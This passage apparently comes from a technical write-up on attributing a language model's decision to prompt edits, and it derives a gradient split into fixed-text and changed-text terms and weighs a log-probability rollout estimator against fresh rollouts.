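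$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\sum_z P_\lambda(z)\,Q_\lambda(z) = \sum_z P_\lambda(z)\,\frac{dQ_\lambda(z)}{d\lambda} + \sum_z Q_\lambda(z)\,\frac{dP_\lambda(z)}{d\lambda}$$

A backward pass from the decision through one fixed text gives $dQ_\lambda(z)/d\lambda$ for that text. The second sum is the effect of writing different sentences. This effect has a derivative because the probability of each sentence changes smoothly with $\lambda$, even though any one rollout either contains the sentence or doesn't.

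In principle, a researcher could estimate the second sum from rollouts of the unedited model, by multiplying each rollout's outcome by the derivative of the log probability of its text. The same rollouts would work for small edits at every position in the prompt. But these derivatives add up over the words in a rollout, so the estimate becomes noisier as the text gets longer. Replacing *pending* with *shipped* is also not a small edit, so new rollouts would be a safer way to measure its effect.
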